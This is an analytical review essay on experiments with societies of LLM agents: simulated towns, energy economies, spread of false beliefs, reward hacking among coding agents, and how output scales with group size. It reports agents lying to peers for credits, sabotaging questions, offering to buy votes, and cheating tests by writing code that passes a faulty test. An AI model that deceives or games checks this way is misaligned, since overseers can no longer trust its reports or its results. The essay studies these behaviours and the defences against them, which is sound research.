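Emergence AI, a startup in New York, put ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days of real time. The town has more than 40 locations and New York's actual weather, and the agents can access the news and the internet. They act through more than 120 tools, which are commands for actions such as walking somewhere, sending a message or writing a blog post. Many tools work only in one place. For example, the program blocks agents from voting anywhere but the town hall.

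Each agent constantly loses energy and dies if it runs out. To recharge, it has to go home and spend a currency called ComputeCredits. It starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the other agents, who vote on which of them deserves a grant. It can also ask for credits or steal them.

The designers wrote a constitution of five articles, which agents can amend. A proposal passes when 70 percent of all agents support it, so with ten agents alive, the proposer needs six others. A separate language-model program, the town hall administrator, then carries out the decision. It can change the constitution, add a tool, create an agent or delete one.

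### Five worlds

Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of the town with the same roles, rules and starting conditions, changing only the models. The table shows violations (punches, thefts, arson and similar acts) as a share of everything the agents did. The mixed world's overall rate is an estimate from the rates for its four models.

| World | Alive at the end | Votes | Articles added | Violations |
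|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 332, with 98% in favor | 32 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Between 55% and 85% in favor | 12 | 5.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Few, mostly in favor | 0 | 4.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | None | 0 | 0.4% |
| All four models | 3 | The most votes, close to 55% in favor | 15 | About 1.4% |

All the agents in the Grok world died within four days. They punched, threatened and robbed one another from the first day, and the thefts may have hastened their deaths, since an agent without credits can't recharge. The GPT-5-mini agents were peaceful but did too little to stay alive. Everyone in the Gemini world survived, but crime kept rising, and the agents kept up elaborate shared stories that didn't match the state of the town.

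Akkil and colleagues count no crimes in the Claude world and 237 in the mixed world. An earlier post by Emergence AI, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, gives 352 for the mixed world, and Akkil and colleagues don't explain the difference. They also report inconsistent figures for one agent, Flora, with 28 acts of arson in one passage and 56 in another. Such errors probably don't account for the large differences between worlds, but the exact totals are not very reliable.

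The prompts also contributed to the amount of crime. Agents have a need called influence, and the prompt lists punching and intimidation among the ways to satisfy it, then adds that violence is criminal. The "conflict mediator" has instructions to create conflict, including through "physical confrontations", and the "intel specialist" has instructions to take what it can. These two agents threw the first punches in the Grok world. Every world had the same prompts, so the prompts can't explain why the Claude agents never hit anyone.

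### Was the Claude world governed?

The designers supplied the voting procedure and some of the ideas the agents voted for. On the first day, Flora proposed a tax on inactive agents. Its role description told it to propose taxes and said that the economy should "punish inaction and reward impact." Another early law extended an article already in the constitution by requiring public claims to be testable.

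The 98 percent approval is harder to interpret. Emergence AI describes it as a possible rubber stamp, and Akkil and colleagues apply that label to any rate above 85 percent. Agents had explicit instructions to weigh each proposal and not "simply vote 'for' everything", yet they cast only about seven votes against in 15 days. That looks like the agreeableness of Smallville's residents, but the proposals may also have been sensible, or the agents who wrote them may have dropped the unpopular ones before a vote. The rate also excludes agents who didn't vote. An average of 5.7 agents voted on each proposal, and because a proposal passes automatically with its sixth supporter, up to three others may never have given an opinion. Adding a few plainly harmful proposals would show whether the agents were reading what they approved.

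An institution also has to change behavior. The town hall could do that. Emergence AI describes an agent called Mira casting the deciding vote for its own deletion. But the measure only counts the 32 new articles, not whether anyone obeyed them. Akkil and colleagues don't report whether inactive agents paid Flora's tax, and they didn't run a control with a frozen constitution, which is what made Project Sid's tax vote informative.

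The best evidence that a law had some effect comes from the Claude world, where the articles on testable claims rewarded experiments. Some agents responded by planning to publish false statements and measure how the others reacted. The agents' laws did little to extend what they could do. They added one tool to the Claude world, and agents used it six times.

### Lies appeared later than crimes

The peaceful Claude world also had the most confirmed lies. Akkil and colleagues had a language model check all 70,489 actions in the five worlds for deception, then compared its findings with records of credits, votes and events. In 18 confirmed cases, a Claude agent falsely told another that it had no credits and would shut down without help. The mixed world had seven such cases, the Grok world four and the Gemini world three.

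The gap is smaller than it looks, because one false plea sent to five agents is counted five times and the Grok agents had only four days in which to lie. Akkil and colleagues say that the rules prohibited deception, but the prompts and constitution they print don't prohibit it.

The checker flagged nothing in the Claude world for the first nine days, so a one-week run would have shown a society with neither crime nor deception. This is the study's best argument for long runs. It also weakens the study's conclusion that a world's outcome is largely visible within the first week, which may be true of survival and violence but wasn't true of honesty.

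Flags for possible deception had to be checked against the records, which confirmed only 12 of the 28 in the mixed world. Seven were wrong, in some cases because an agent had truthfully reported a theft or a fire, and the other nine concerned claims that no record could settle. The number of offers to buy votes also overstated how many votes were traded. Grok agents made about 25 offers, but only two vote trades went through across all five worlds, and in one of those the recipient returned the money.

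### Mixing the models

In the mixed world, two agents ran on Claude, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok and three on Gemini. Two of the Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 rule violations. Grok agents broke the rules in 0.4 percent of their actions, down from 4.6 percent in the all-Grok world. Gemini's rate fell from 5.3 to 4.2 percent. If each agent had behaved as its model did in a single-model world, there would have been roughly 385 violations.

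Claude's rate rose from zero to 0.04 percent. Akkil and colleagues call such changes normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of those around it. Emergence AI goes further and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. The evidence for Claude is three acts by one agent, Kade. After Flora burned down Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade responded by threatening Flora once and stealing from it twice. Nobody burned Kade's home in the Claude world, so the episode may show how Claude responds to provocation rather than a change in its norms. The other Claude agent committed no violations in the same surroundings.

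The fall in Grok's rate is larger, but the roles Grok was given could also explain it. Each agent kept its role in every world, so the three Grok agents in the mixed world were the scientist, the architect and the intel specialist. The conflict mediator and resource strategist, both prominent in the Grok world's early fights, ran on Gemini. Comparing the same three roles in both worlds would show how much of the fall came from living among other models. Akkil and colleagues make a similar comparison for Kade's role. Violations were 3.6 percent of its actions when it ran on Grok among Grok agents, and 0.07 percent when it ran on Claude in the mixed world.

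Akkil told Shaastra that behavior spreads among agents, with one that receives a hug tending to hug others within the hour, and that crime spreads the same way. The published results do not measure this. They show crime in the mixed world leveling off, which Akkil and colleagues attribute to saturation or growing restraint. The company's post mentions a simpler possibility, that seven of the ten agents had died.

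The survivors of the mixed world also came to believe, wrongly, that a new agent was coming. They had voted to create the agent, Lux, and the administrator marked the proposal as carried out, but Lux never appeared. The two Claude agents published a welcome letter, and the group spent several days preparing for the arrival. Akkil and colleagues list Lux among their verified cases of misinformation, but an honest mistake seems at least as likely, since the agents had an official record that the proposal had been carried out.

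The same two agents produced something closer to research. On day 12, one of them, Lovely, published an analysis of 2,110 logged actions. It cited four earlier papers by residents, including one by Kade, and made four predictions with probabilities. The agents' interest in science came from the prompt, which called it the town's "richest calling", but they chose the subject and built on each other's work. Nobody checked whether the analysis was any good.

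### One run and unequal models

Akkil and colleagues explicitly do not present the outcome as a ranking, although Angelo (2026) did in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*. They ran each world several times and say that its general character stayed the same across runs, but they report figures from only one run of each. They also chose models partly for their price. Claude Sonnet was its developer's middle-tier model, whereas the others were small or fast versions, and Grok ran with its reasoning switched off. Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the project's GitHub page, announced a second season with larger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

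The company also devised the measures and assigned the overall labels. It labeled the GPT-5-mini world "dysfunction", although all ten agents had died and the company's definition of that category requires an intact population. The mixed world, which had three survivors, scored highest on places visited, tools used and public writing. Those scores cover the whole run, so they include the work of agents that died before the end.

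### Families and authority

Ji and colleagues simulate two clans and six unrelated agents, and run each condition five times, which makes theirs a more repeatable test of long-run structure. Each round, the program groups agents into communities by how close they feel to one another. The agents discuss who should do what, but none has the power to give orders.

Some agents nevertheless acquired authority, which Ji and colleagues measure by how far others adopt an agent's proposals. The agents that proposed the most had the most authority, while talking more or having earned more made no clear difference. The measure partly builds in this link, since an agent that proposes nothing can't have its proposals adopted. Still, favoring agents for how much work they propose rather than for their past success would be a poor way to choose leaders for a difficult project.

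Only 6.9 percent of proposals went from one clan to the other, compared with about 24 percent if agents had addressed one another at random. But agents make proposals within their communities, so the program's grouping of close agents helped keep the clans apart.

The evidence for a division of labor is weaker than the scores of 0.972 and 0.985 suggest. The score is the cosine similarity between an agent's preferences and its skills. An agent that is equally good at all three jobs and has preferences of 40, 30 and 30 percent would score 0.99 without specializing in anything.

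Ji and colleagues also removed the modules that handle emotion, ethics and social identity. The division-of-labor score stayed just as high, so they conclude that this pattern comes largely from the language model. But authority fell by 70 percent with DeepSeek-V3 and 39 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and proposals between clans almost disappeared, so the modules supplied much of the social structure. Results for a third model, GPT-4o-mini, match DeepSeek's to the last digit on most measures. Two different models are unlikely to do that, so the match may be a copying error and shouldn't count as a replication.

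### When thinking costs energy

Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made survival depend directly on computing. Five agents, each running on a different small open model, spend energy on every token (a word or part of a word) they generate:

*C* = 0.015 × *T* × √*S*

where *T* is the number of tokens and *S* is the model's size in billions of parameters. A thousand tokens cost 30 units for a model of size 4 and 45 for one of size 9. Agents earn 200, 500 or 800 units by answering exam questions, and split the reward if several answer the same one correctly. An agent with no energy stops until another donates some.

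Hansen and colleagues compared two goals over 30 rounds, with five runs of each. When prompted to maximize their own energy, the agents never donated. The three smaller models survived every run, while the two larger ones, which generated far more text, ran out of energy every time. When prompted to maximize the group's total energy, agents donated repeatedly to revive the larger models. The agent running on Gemma used 29 percent of its turns to donate and ran out of energy itself in two of the five runs.

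This generosity didn't serve the goal. Every agent earned less per unit of energy spent than under competition, and none earned as much as it spent. The agents kept reviving the members that wasted the most energy. Donations stopped when Hansen and colleagues made each token use the same small amount of energy for every model, because then no agent ran out.

Agents could recommend actions to one another before choosing. Without this discussion, they picked the same question more often under the group goal (21.4 times per run, up from 8.6), but they generally survived longer because talking no longer used up their resources. Altera had described a similar trade-off in Minecraft, but without figures.

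In one version, agents could sabotage a question so that it paid nothing. Only one model did so, four times in all and only under competition. Competitive agents were also selfish in a less obvious way, more often recommending one question to several others while planning to avoid it themselves.

### Model, mix and population size

None of these studies varied the population size, so they can't prove that the choice of model matters more. But when Emergence World changed the model and kept the population at ten, all the agents survived with one model and all were dead within four days with another.

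Such differences probably wouldn't average out with more agents. In the experiments on conventions, larger groups of agents running on one model followed their shared preferences more reliably, and the same could happen with a shared tendency to retaliate or to approve every proposal. Mixing models might help, as it apparently did with Grok, or it might expose a well-behaved model to a few agents that cause most of the damage. Testing each model separately wouldn't show which would happen. Running the same mix of models with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, several times at each size and with roles shuffled among the models, would separate the effect of the mix from the effect of size.

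## 2024 to 2026: how errors and bad habits spread

The survivors in Emergence World who spent days preparing for Lux relied on one false record. In a larger group, a mistake like that can reach many more agents, and it may look well supported by the time it does.

### How one mistake becomes a group's

Suppose an agent in a group that studies medicines misreads a table. It concludes that a drug lowers blood pressure, although the trial found no effect. The mistake can then spread in four steps:

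1. The program stores the conclusion in the agent's memory, and later prompts present it as something the agent knows.
2. The agent tells two others, which plan their own work around it, much as Bob in Project Sid's example might plan to mine with a pickaxe he never received.
3. One of them writes the claim in the group's shared notes without saying where it came from.
4. The first agent searches the notes, finds that others agree and becomes more confident.

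All of this apparent confirmation comes from one misread table. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes errors spreading in the same ways: agents treat what their peers write as premises, find repeated claims more persuasive, and retrieve unverified claims from storage.

Long tasks give such mistakes more chances to start. If every model call has a 1 percent chance of an error, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in *n* calls is:

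*P* = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each call has an independent 1 percent chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 10 percent over 10 calls, 63 percent over 100 and 99 percent over 500. A check after each call that catches nine errors in ten would reduce the chance of an uncaught error over 100 calls to about 10 percent. An error doesn't always spoil the result, since it may be trivial or a later call may catch it. But when each call depends on the one before, all the later calls build on the error.

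### A simple model of contagion

Whether a false belief spreads depends on how many new believers each holder creates before someone corrects it. On average, this number is:

*R* = *c* × *p* × *d*

where *c* is the number of agents a holder tells per round, *p* is the chance that each of them believes it, and *d* is the number of rounds before correction. If *R* is above 1, each generation of believers is larger than the last. If it is below 1, the belief dies out. In this invented example, ten agents start with the same false belief in a very large population:

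| Situation | *c* | *p* | *d* | *R* | Holders after five generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few contacts | 4 | 10% | 2 | 0.8 | 3 |
| More contacts | 10 | 10% | 2 | 2.0 | 320 |
| More contacts and a check that blocks 70% of false claims | 10 | 3% | 2 | 0.6 | 1 |

A belief spreads more slowly once many of a believer's contacts already share it. If agents can fall for it again after a correction, the share of believers levels off at 1 − 1/*R*, or half the population when *R* is 2. Durupinar (2026), in *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, saw a similar pattern in small simulated crowds, where alarm spread from a few frightened agents and leveled off with part of the crowd still alarmed. The simulation used a language model to predict how each agent would react to its neighbors' faces, voices and movements, with no rule that copied emotions between agents. Whether alarm spread at all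 depended partly on which model was used.

The contagion model assumes that agents get a false belief only from one another, which isn't true of copies of one language model. Given the same table, they may all misread it in the same way. If *R* is 0.8, the belief should die out, but if ten more agents make the mistake independently in each generation, the number of holders settles at 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50. Blocking every message would still leave ten new holders in each generation. The contagion model also treats each contact as a separate chance to be fooled, whereas agents may conform to a majority when several peers repeat the same claim.

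### False beliefs in groups of 2 to 104

An early experiment, in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (2024), put five agents in a chat room for three rounds. One of them held a false belief, such as that the baseball player Kenny Lofton played football. Before the chat, none of the other four gave the false answer. Afterward, they gave it 38 to 51 percent of the time on one set of 1,000 facts, depending on the model. The share grew with the number of rounds.

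In groups of two, the other agent adopted the false answer 46 percent of the time, but the average fell to 29 percent in groups of ten, perhaps because the one mistaken agent had to compete with nine others. After the conversations ended, agents that answered questions by searching stored chat records still gave the false answer 27 to 51 percent of the time. The models were small ones from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents, though current agents also store and search their records.

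Teams of agents working on a task can accept false statements even more readily. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used six popular software frameworks to build teams of three or four agents, and put one false statement, an outdated notice about a data source, in the first agent's instructions. With five frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, and with the sixth, 89 percent did. Some teams included a reviewer, but a reviewer with no other source of information could hardly have known that the notice was out of date.

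In teams where a supervisor relayed all the messages, a false claim reached everyone if it started with the supervisor, but only 10 to 16 percent of the team if it started with a worker.

Xie and colleagues also fitted a contagion model to the spread of a meaningless codeword in teams of five. When all five agents could read one another's messages, each link had a 37 percent chance of passing the codeword on in each round, and each agent that had it had a 2.5 percent chance of dropping it. Each agent had four contacts, so *R* was about 4 × 0.37 / 0.025 = 59. A false claim would probably have a much lower *R*, because agents could correct it.

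In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) connected each of 104 agents to about six neighbors and gave a few agents extreme views that never changed. In a financial-crisis scenario, agents rated on a seven-point scale how willing they were to withdraw their savings, sell investments and spread rumors, and how strongly they expected a collapse. The other agents moved an average of 2.79 points toward the extreme position when there was one extremist and 2.76 points when there were ten.

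The experiment can't establish that one extremist is as influential as ten. Chen and colleagues compared the final ratings with a survey taken before the agents interacted, and they didn't run the crisis without extremists. Agents that spend several rounds reading and writing about a banking crisis may become alarmed even without extremists, which would also explain why the number of extremists made no difference.

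Their other test did have a control. Agents repeatedly played a game in which both players gain from cooperating but each is tempted to betray the other. With GPT-5.5, adding five agents that always betrayed lowered the cooperation rate from 95.4 to 83.0 percent. If the other agents had never cooperated with these five but otherwise played as before, the rate would have fallen to about 86 percent. The remaining 3 points probably came from games between ordinary agents, so a little of the distrust seems to have spread.

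Some agents also recovered without help. In an election scenario, ordinary agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved 2.5 points toward the extremists in the first round, nearly as far as agents running on three other models. A round later, the Claude agents had moved more than halfway back, and after five rounds they were 0.7 points from where they began. The other models' agents showed no such recovery in the two rounds before their runs ended.

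### Cheats that travel through code

Habits, like beliefs, can spread between agents. The best-studied example is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. A coding agent might write a program that passes the tests without solving the problem.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models until they cheated in this way, then showed the code these models wrote to agents running on 14 models, presenting it as a teammate's work. When shown ten examples of the more contagious cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85 percent of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in about 77 percent and Claude Opus 5 in 17 percent. GPT-5.5 and most of the weaker models almost never cheated, though some of the weaker models may have been unable to make the cheat work.

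The researchers then removed the original cheater and let each agent learn from the passing submissions of the agent before it. Across all the problems, genuine solutions generally diluted the cheats. But on problems that a model could solve honestly at most half the time, cheating persisted in several chains, and it grew in some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents.

A version of the contagion model shows why difficulty matters. Suppose each agent reads *k* passing submissions, copies a single cheat among them with probability θ, and solves a problem honestly with probability *u*. While cheats are rare, their share of the passing submissions is multiplied at each step by about:

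*R* = *k*θ / *u*

Cheats spread most easily when few honest submissions pass. If agents read five submissions and θ is 10 percent, *R* is 0.6 when they solve 90 percent of the problems and 1.7 when they solve 30 percent.

In the Gemini chains, comments justifying the cheat also became more common and more persuasive as it spread, so later agents saw a better argument for cheating than the first agent did.

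### Vaid's 17 experiments

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied the extreme case, in which honest work can never pass. Each agent gets a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which requires a wrong answer. The instructions forbid writing code to suit particular tests. An agent can honestly submit correct code that fails, stop and report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code that produces the wrong answer.

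Vaid fixed the design and analysis of each experiment before running it. The total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once per round, and about four-fifths ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The largest group had 256 members.

When Luna agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 agents that worked for three rounds. Before submitting, each agent could open a record of its teammates' code from the previous round, labeled "accepted" or "rejected". In the first round the record was empty, yet 33 percent cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code counted as accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

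Once cheats appeared in the record, they spread quickly. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Some of that gap could come from the problems, since a problem that leads one agent to cheat may lead its teammates to cheat as well. In a later experiment, Vaid therefore controlled what the record contained. Adding one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent for Luna, from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

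Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This shows that an agent could recognize the faulty test and refuse to copy what its team had accepted. The result isn't evidence that one company's models are generally immune, because Hu and colleagues found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

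To test whether cheating could spread from one agent through a large organization, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 Luna agents. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and saw its six neighbors' code from the previous round, without labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

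On one of the two problems, when the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters grew from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. The planted cheater had only six neighbors, about 3 percent of the agents that were free to choose, so most of the agents that cheated in the first round probably came up with a cheat without having seen one. Seeing honest work fail may have encouraged them. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six teammates' honest code fail, and none did when the record was empty. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so a planted cheat doesn't always spread.

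### Why rejecting a cheat gave little protection

A natural remedy is to reject cheats and tell the team. Vaid tried several versions of this with Luna agents. The table combines results from different experiments, so small differences between rows may not mean much.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' code (working alone) | 7% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
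| A cheat without a label | 64% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalized the cheater | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 96% |

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that then saw the cheat still cheated. When an automatic label marked the cheat as rejected, most agents copied it.

Vaid offers two explanations, and both probably apply. The first is that agents treat an "accepted" label as permission to cheat, which is why identical code spread more with the label than without it. The second is that the record shows agents how to cheat. Every honest solution fails the faulty test, so a recorded cheat is an example of the only kind of code that passes. Even an anonymous snippet of such code raised cheating among agents working alone from 4 to 12 out of 60. When a cheat is marked as rejected, agents no longer have permission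 to use it, but they can still see how it works. Vaid did not test deleting rejected cheats from the record.

Warnings from honest teammates worked better, provided they came early. When the cheat had no label, a message in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 out of 84. In another experiment, a single unlabeled cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when there was no warning, 12 when there was one and 2 when there were two. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning. Placement mattered too, as a note in the record from an honest agent that had stopped work made almost no difference.

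Warnings kept cheating in the networks to 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without them. However, Vaid had made a quarter of each network honest agents, and a real group might have far fewer members ready to speak up.

### Tracing claims and clearing memories

Software can also stop a false claim before other agents read it. Xie and colleagues built a layer that splits each message into separate claims and records where each claim came from and what it depends on. If a claim contradicts something already confirmed, the layer returns the message to its author for rewriting. It can pass on uncertain claims with a warning tag or check them against a knowledge base first.

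They tested the layer by planting false claims in three of the frameworks. When agents only reviewed their own messages before sending them, 32 percent of the final results were free of the false claim. The version of the layer that used the fewest tokens raised this to 89 percent, and the strictest version raised it to 94 percent. For each usable result without the false claim, these versions used 1.7 and 4.5 times as many tokens as self-review, respectively.

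Blocking was essential. With detection alone, only 3 percent of results were free of the false claim, about the same as with no protection. Similarly, Vaid's rejected cheats stayed where other agents could read them.

The layer has two limits that matter for larger projects. It reduced the chance of passing on a false claim from 42 to 7 percent per link in one team and from 26 to 5 percent in another, but both teams remained above the threshold for spread under Xie and colleagues' formula. These short jobs ended before the claims could spread far, which may not hold for a project that lasts weeks. The layer could also consult a knowledge base, and no such collection of answers exists for a new research question.

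Correcting an error early also saves work. In one of Xie and colleagues' teams, agents did 1 round of work based on the error before a correction at the second step, and 3.9 rounds before a correction at the sixth. A later correction almost by definition leaves more time for mistaken work, so the difference doesn't show that the agents had become harder to persuade.

Limiting what agents remember can stop a habit from carrying over to new work. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. When agents continued in the same conversation, 70 percent of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 percent cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32 percent if it had not. Starting afresh removed most of the carried-over effect, but not the cheating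 that would have happened anyway. A group that discards its conversations also loses useful lessons.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

A second agent can catch an error only if it doesn't make the same one. Hu and colleagues found that code review, by either the agent that wrote the code or a separate one, reduced the number of cheats that got through, but separate reviewers sometimes rejected genuine solutions.

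Models from different companies share many mistakes, so using a different model as the reviewer may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

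An invented example shows how much protection this removes. Suppose one model is wrong on 10 percent of questions, and a second model approves any answer that matches its own. If the second model is also wrong 10 percent of the time, independently, and picks at random among three wrong answers, it approves a wrong answer on 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.3 percent, of all questions. Now suppose it is still wrong on 10 percent of questions overall, but on half of those the first model got wrong, and that it gives the same wrong answer in 60 percent of these shared errors. It then approves a wrong answer on 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 3 percent, of all questions, which is nine times as many.

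Different models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Asking all three models was therefore only slightly more informative than asking one.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but voting doesn't show which model is right. For code, a group can sometimes identify a correct program by running each one on tests the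 agents have never seen. Vaid recommends doing this before marking anything as accepted.

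## 2026: does output grow with population?

To find out whether a larger group achieves more, researchers need to give the same task to groups of several sizes and measure what each produces. The experiments on critical group size varied the number of agents but measured only agreement. The Superminds Test couldn't vary the number of agents, though it did measure results. Among the open-ended societies, Project Sid came closest to such a test by counting the items its agents collected in Minecraft.

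### Counting items in Minecraft

Minecraft has about 1,000 kinds of item, and many of them can be obtained only by using others. To mine diamonds, for example, a player needs an iron pickaxe. Making one takes smelted iron, which requires coal and a stone pickaxe. The number of different items an agent has collected is therefore a reasonable measure of its progress.

In *Project Sid*, Ahn and colleagues started 25 agents with nothing, placed them too far apart to meet, and told them to explore and gather. After 30 minutes, the average agent had 17 kinds of item. Some had fewer than 5 and the best had 30 to 40, mainly because some started in rich forests and others in caves. The researchers then ran 49 agents under the same conditions for four hours. Together, the agents found about 320 kinds of item and then stopped finding new ones.

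The 49 agents found 320 items, about 19 times the single-agent average of 17, but this ratio doesn't measure how much more productive they were, because they had eight times as long and the two figures count different things. The 320 includes any item that at least one of the 49 found. If 49 pupils each list all the rivers they can think of, their combined list will be longer than any one pupil's, even if nobody confers. The Minecraft total likewise combines separate searches. If the conditions really were the same, the agents couldn't have cooperated, because they never met.

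The leveling off happened over time, with the population fixed at 49, so it doesn't show how much another agent would have added.

### What separate searches find

A formula gives the total to expect from agents that search separately. If one agent has a chance *pᵢ* of finding item *i* in the time available, then *N* independent agents all miss it with probability (1 − *pᵢ*)ᴺ. Adding up the chances that at least one agent finds each item gives:

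*expected distinct finds* = Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᴺ]

In this invented example, each agent has a 50 percent chance of finding each of 50 easy items and a 5 percent chance of finding each of 300 harder ones. No agent can find any of the remaining 650.

| Agents | Expected distinct finds | New finds per added agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | |
| 10 | 170 | 14 |
| 49 | 326 | 4 |
| 100 | 348 | 0.4 |
| 500 | 350 | 0.004 |

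With these probabilities, 49 agents that never meet find about as many items as the 49 in Minecraft did. The real probabilities are unknown, but the example shows that agents can reach such a total without cooperating. It also shows why a curve that rises steeply and then flattens isn't evidence that agents are acting as a society.

Cooperation would have to change an agent's chances of obtaining items. An agent given an iron pickaxe by a neighbor might mine diamonds it could never have reached alone, and some of the other 650 unreachable items might become obtainable too. The total could then rise above 350, the limit for any number of isolated agents. To detect this, Ahn and colleagues would have needed to compare 49 agents that could trade with 49 that couldn't.

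Contact between agents can also reduce the number of finds, because they may all follow the same lead. *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (2026) reports this for communicating agents searching for a correct hypothesis. When the agents put more effort into reasoning, they concentrated on the most informative paths, and the average number of different options they tested fell from 25.5 to 11.3 on one task and from 14.2 to 8.8 on another.

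### How many independent agents?

Groups often pool opinions rather than finds, for example by averaging forecasts or voting on an answer. The benefit then depends on how far the agents' errors coincide. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two agents, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones, then *N* agents supply as much information as this number of fully independent ones:

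*effective number* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

Statisticians use the same correction for surveys that question several people from each household, since relatives tend to give similar answers. With a ρ of 0.1, 10 agents count as 5.3 independent agents, 100 count as 9.2 and 1,000 count as 9.9. The total can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 in this case, however large the population. The three models whose forecasting errors had a correlation of 0.77 count as about 1.2 independent models.

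This limit applies to averages and votes. If a program can check whether an answer is right, as a proof checker can, then one correct answer among 1,000 agents is enough. A large population is therefore more useful for problems whose solutions are easy to check.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured effective numbers in groups of 1 to 30 agents, most of them running on small models. The agents answered each question alone, then revised their answers twice after reading everyone else's. On hard multiple-choice questions, the answers of 30 debating agents were hardly more varied than one agent's, with an effective number of about 1.2. Debate can't explain much of this similarity, because the agents agreed almost completely before reading one another's answers.

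On arithmetic problems, where agents disagreed more at the start, debate kept the effective number lower. It stayed near 1.8 with 30 debating agents, but reached about 6 when each agent reread only its own earlier answer. Agreement isn't necessarily bad, since agents also agree when they all find the right answer, and debate corrected more wrong answers than it introduced. But across the tests, reconsidering alone came within 3 percentage points of debating, so most of the benefit came from reconsidering rather than from other agents' arguments.

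Mixing models from different families was the only remedy Bertalanič and Fortuna tried that raised the ceiling. They predicted the effective number for 30 agents from groups of at most five, with an average error of at most 12 percent. They didn't test whether such predictions hold for 1,000 agents or for work lasting more than three rounds.

### More agents with more computing

The largest groups in any direct comparison of population size wrote software. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol six hours to rebuild a large program from scratch. The agents could run the original but not read its code, and hidden tests scored the result. With nobody assigning the work, agents announced what they were taking on, wrote it, and merged it into a shared version.

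Across five programs, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.3 percent with one agent to 20.7 percent with 8, 26.5 percent with 32 and 28.8 percent with 128. On one of the five, the document converter pandoc, the share rose from 33.9 percent with one agent to 50.9 percent with 128 and 55.1 percent with 1,024. Larger groups also reached a given score sooner.

Output therefore grew with population, but so did the computing used. Zhan and colleagues started one agent every 30 seconds during the first hour and one every 3 seconds after that. On this schedule, the 1,024 agents worked for about 4,800 agent-hours, the 128 agents for about 700, and the single agent for 6. The last 4 percentage points on pandoc took nearly six times as many agent-hours as all the earlier progress.

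They report neither repeated runs nor a control in which 128 agents each rebuild pandoc alone and only the best version counts. The best solo version would probably have fallen well short of 50.9 percent, because one agent can write only so much of a large program in six hours. But without that control, nobody can tell how much of the 17-point gain came from cooperation and how much from having more attempts.

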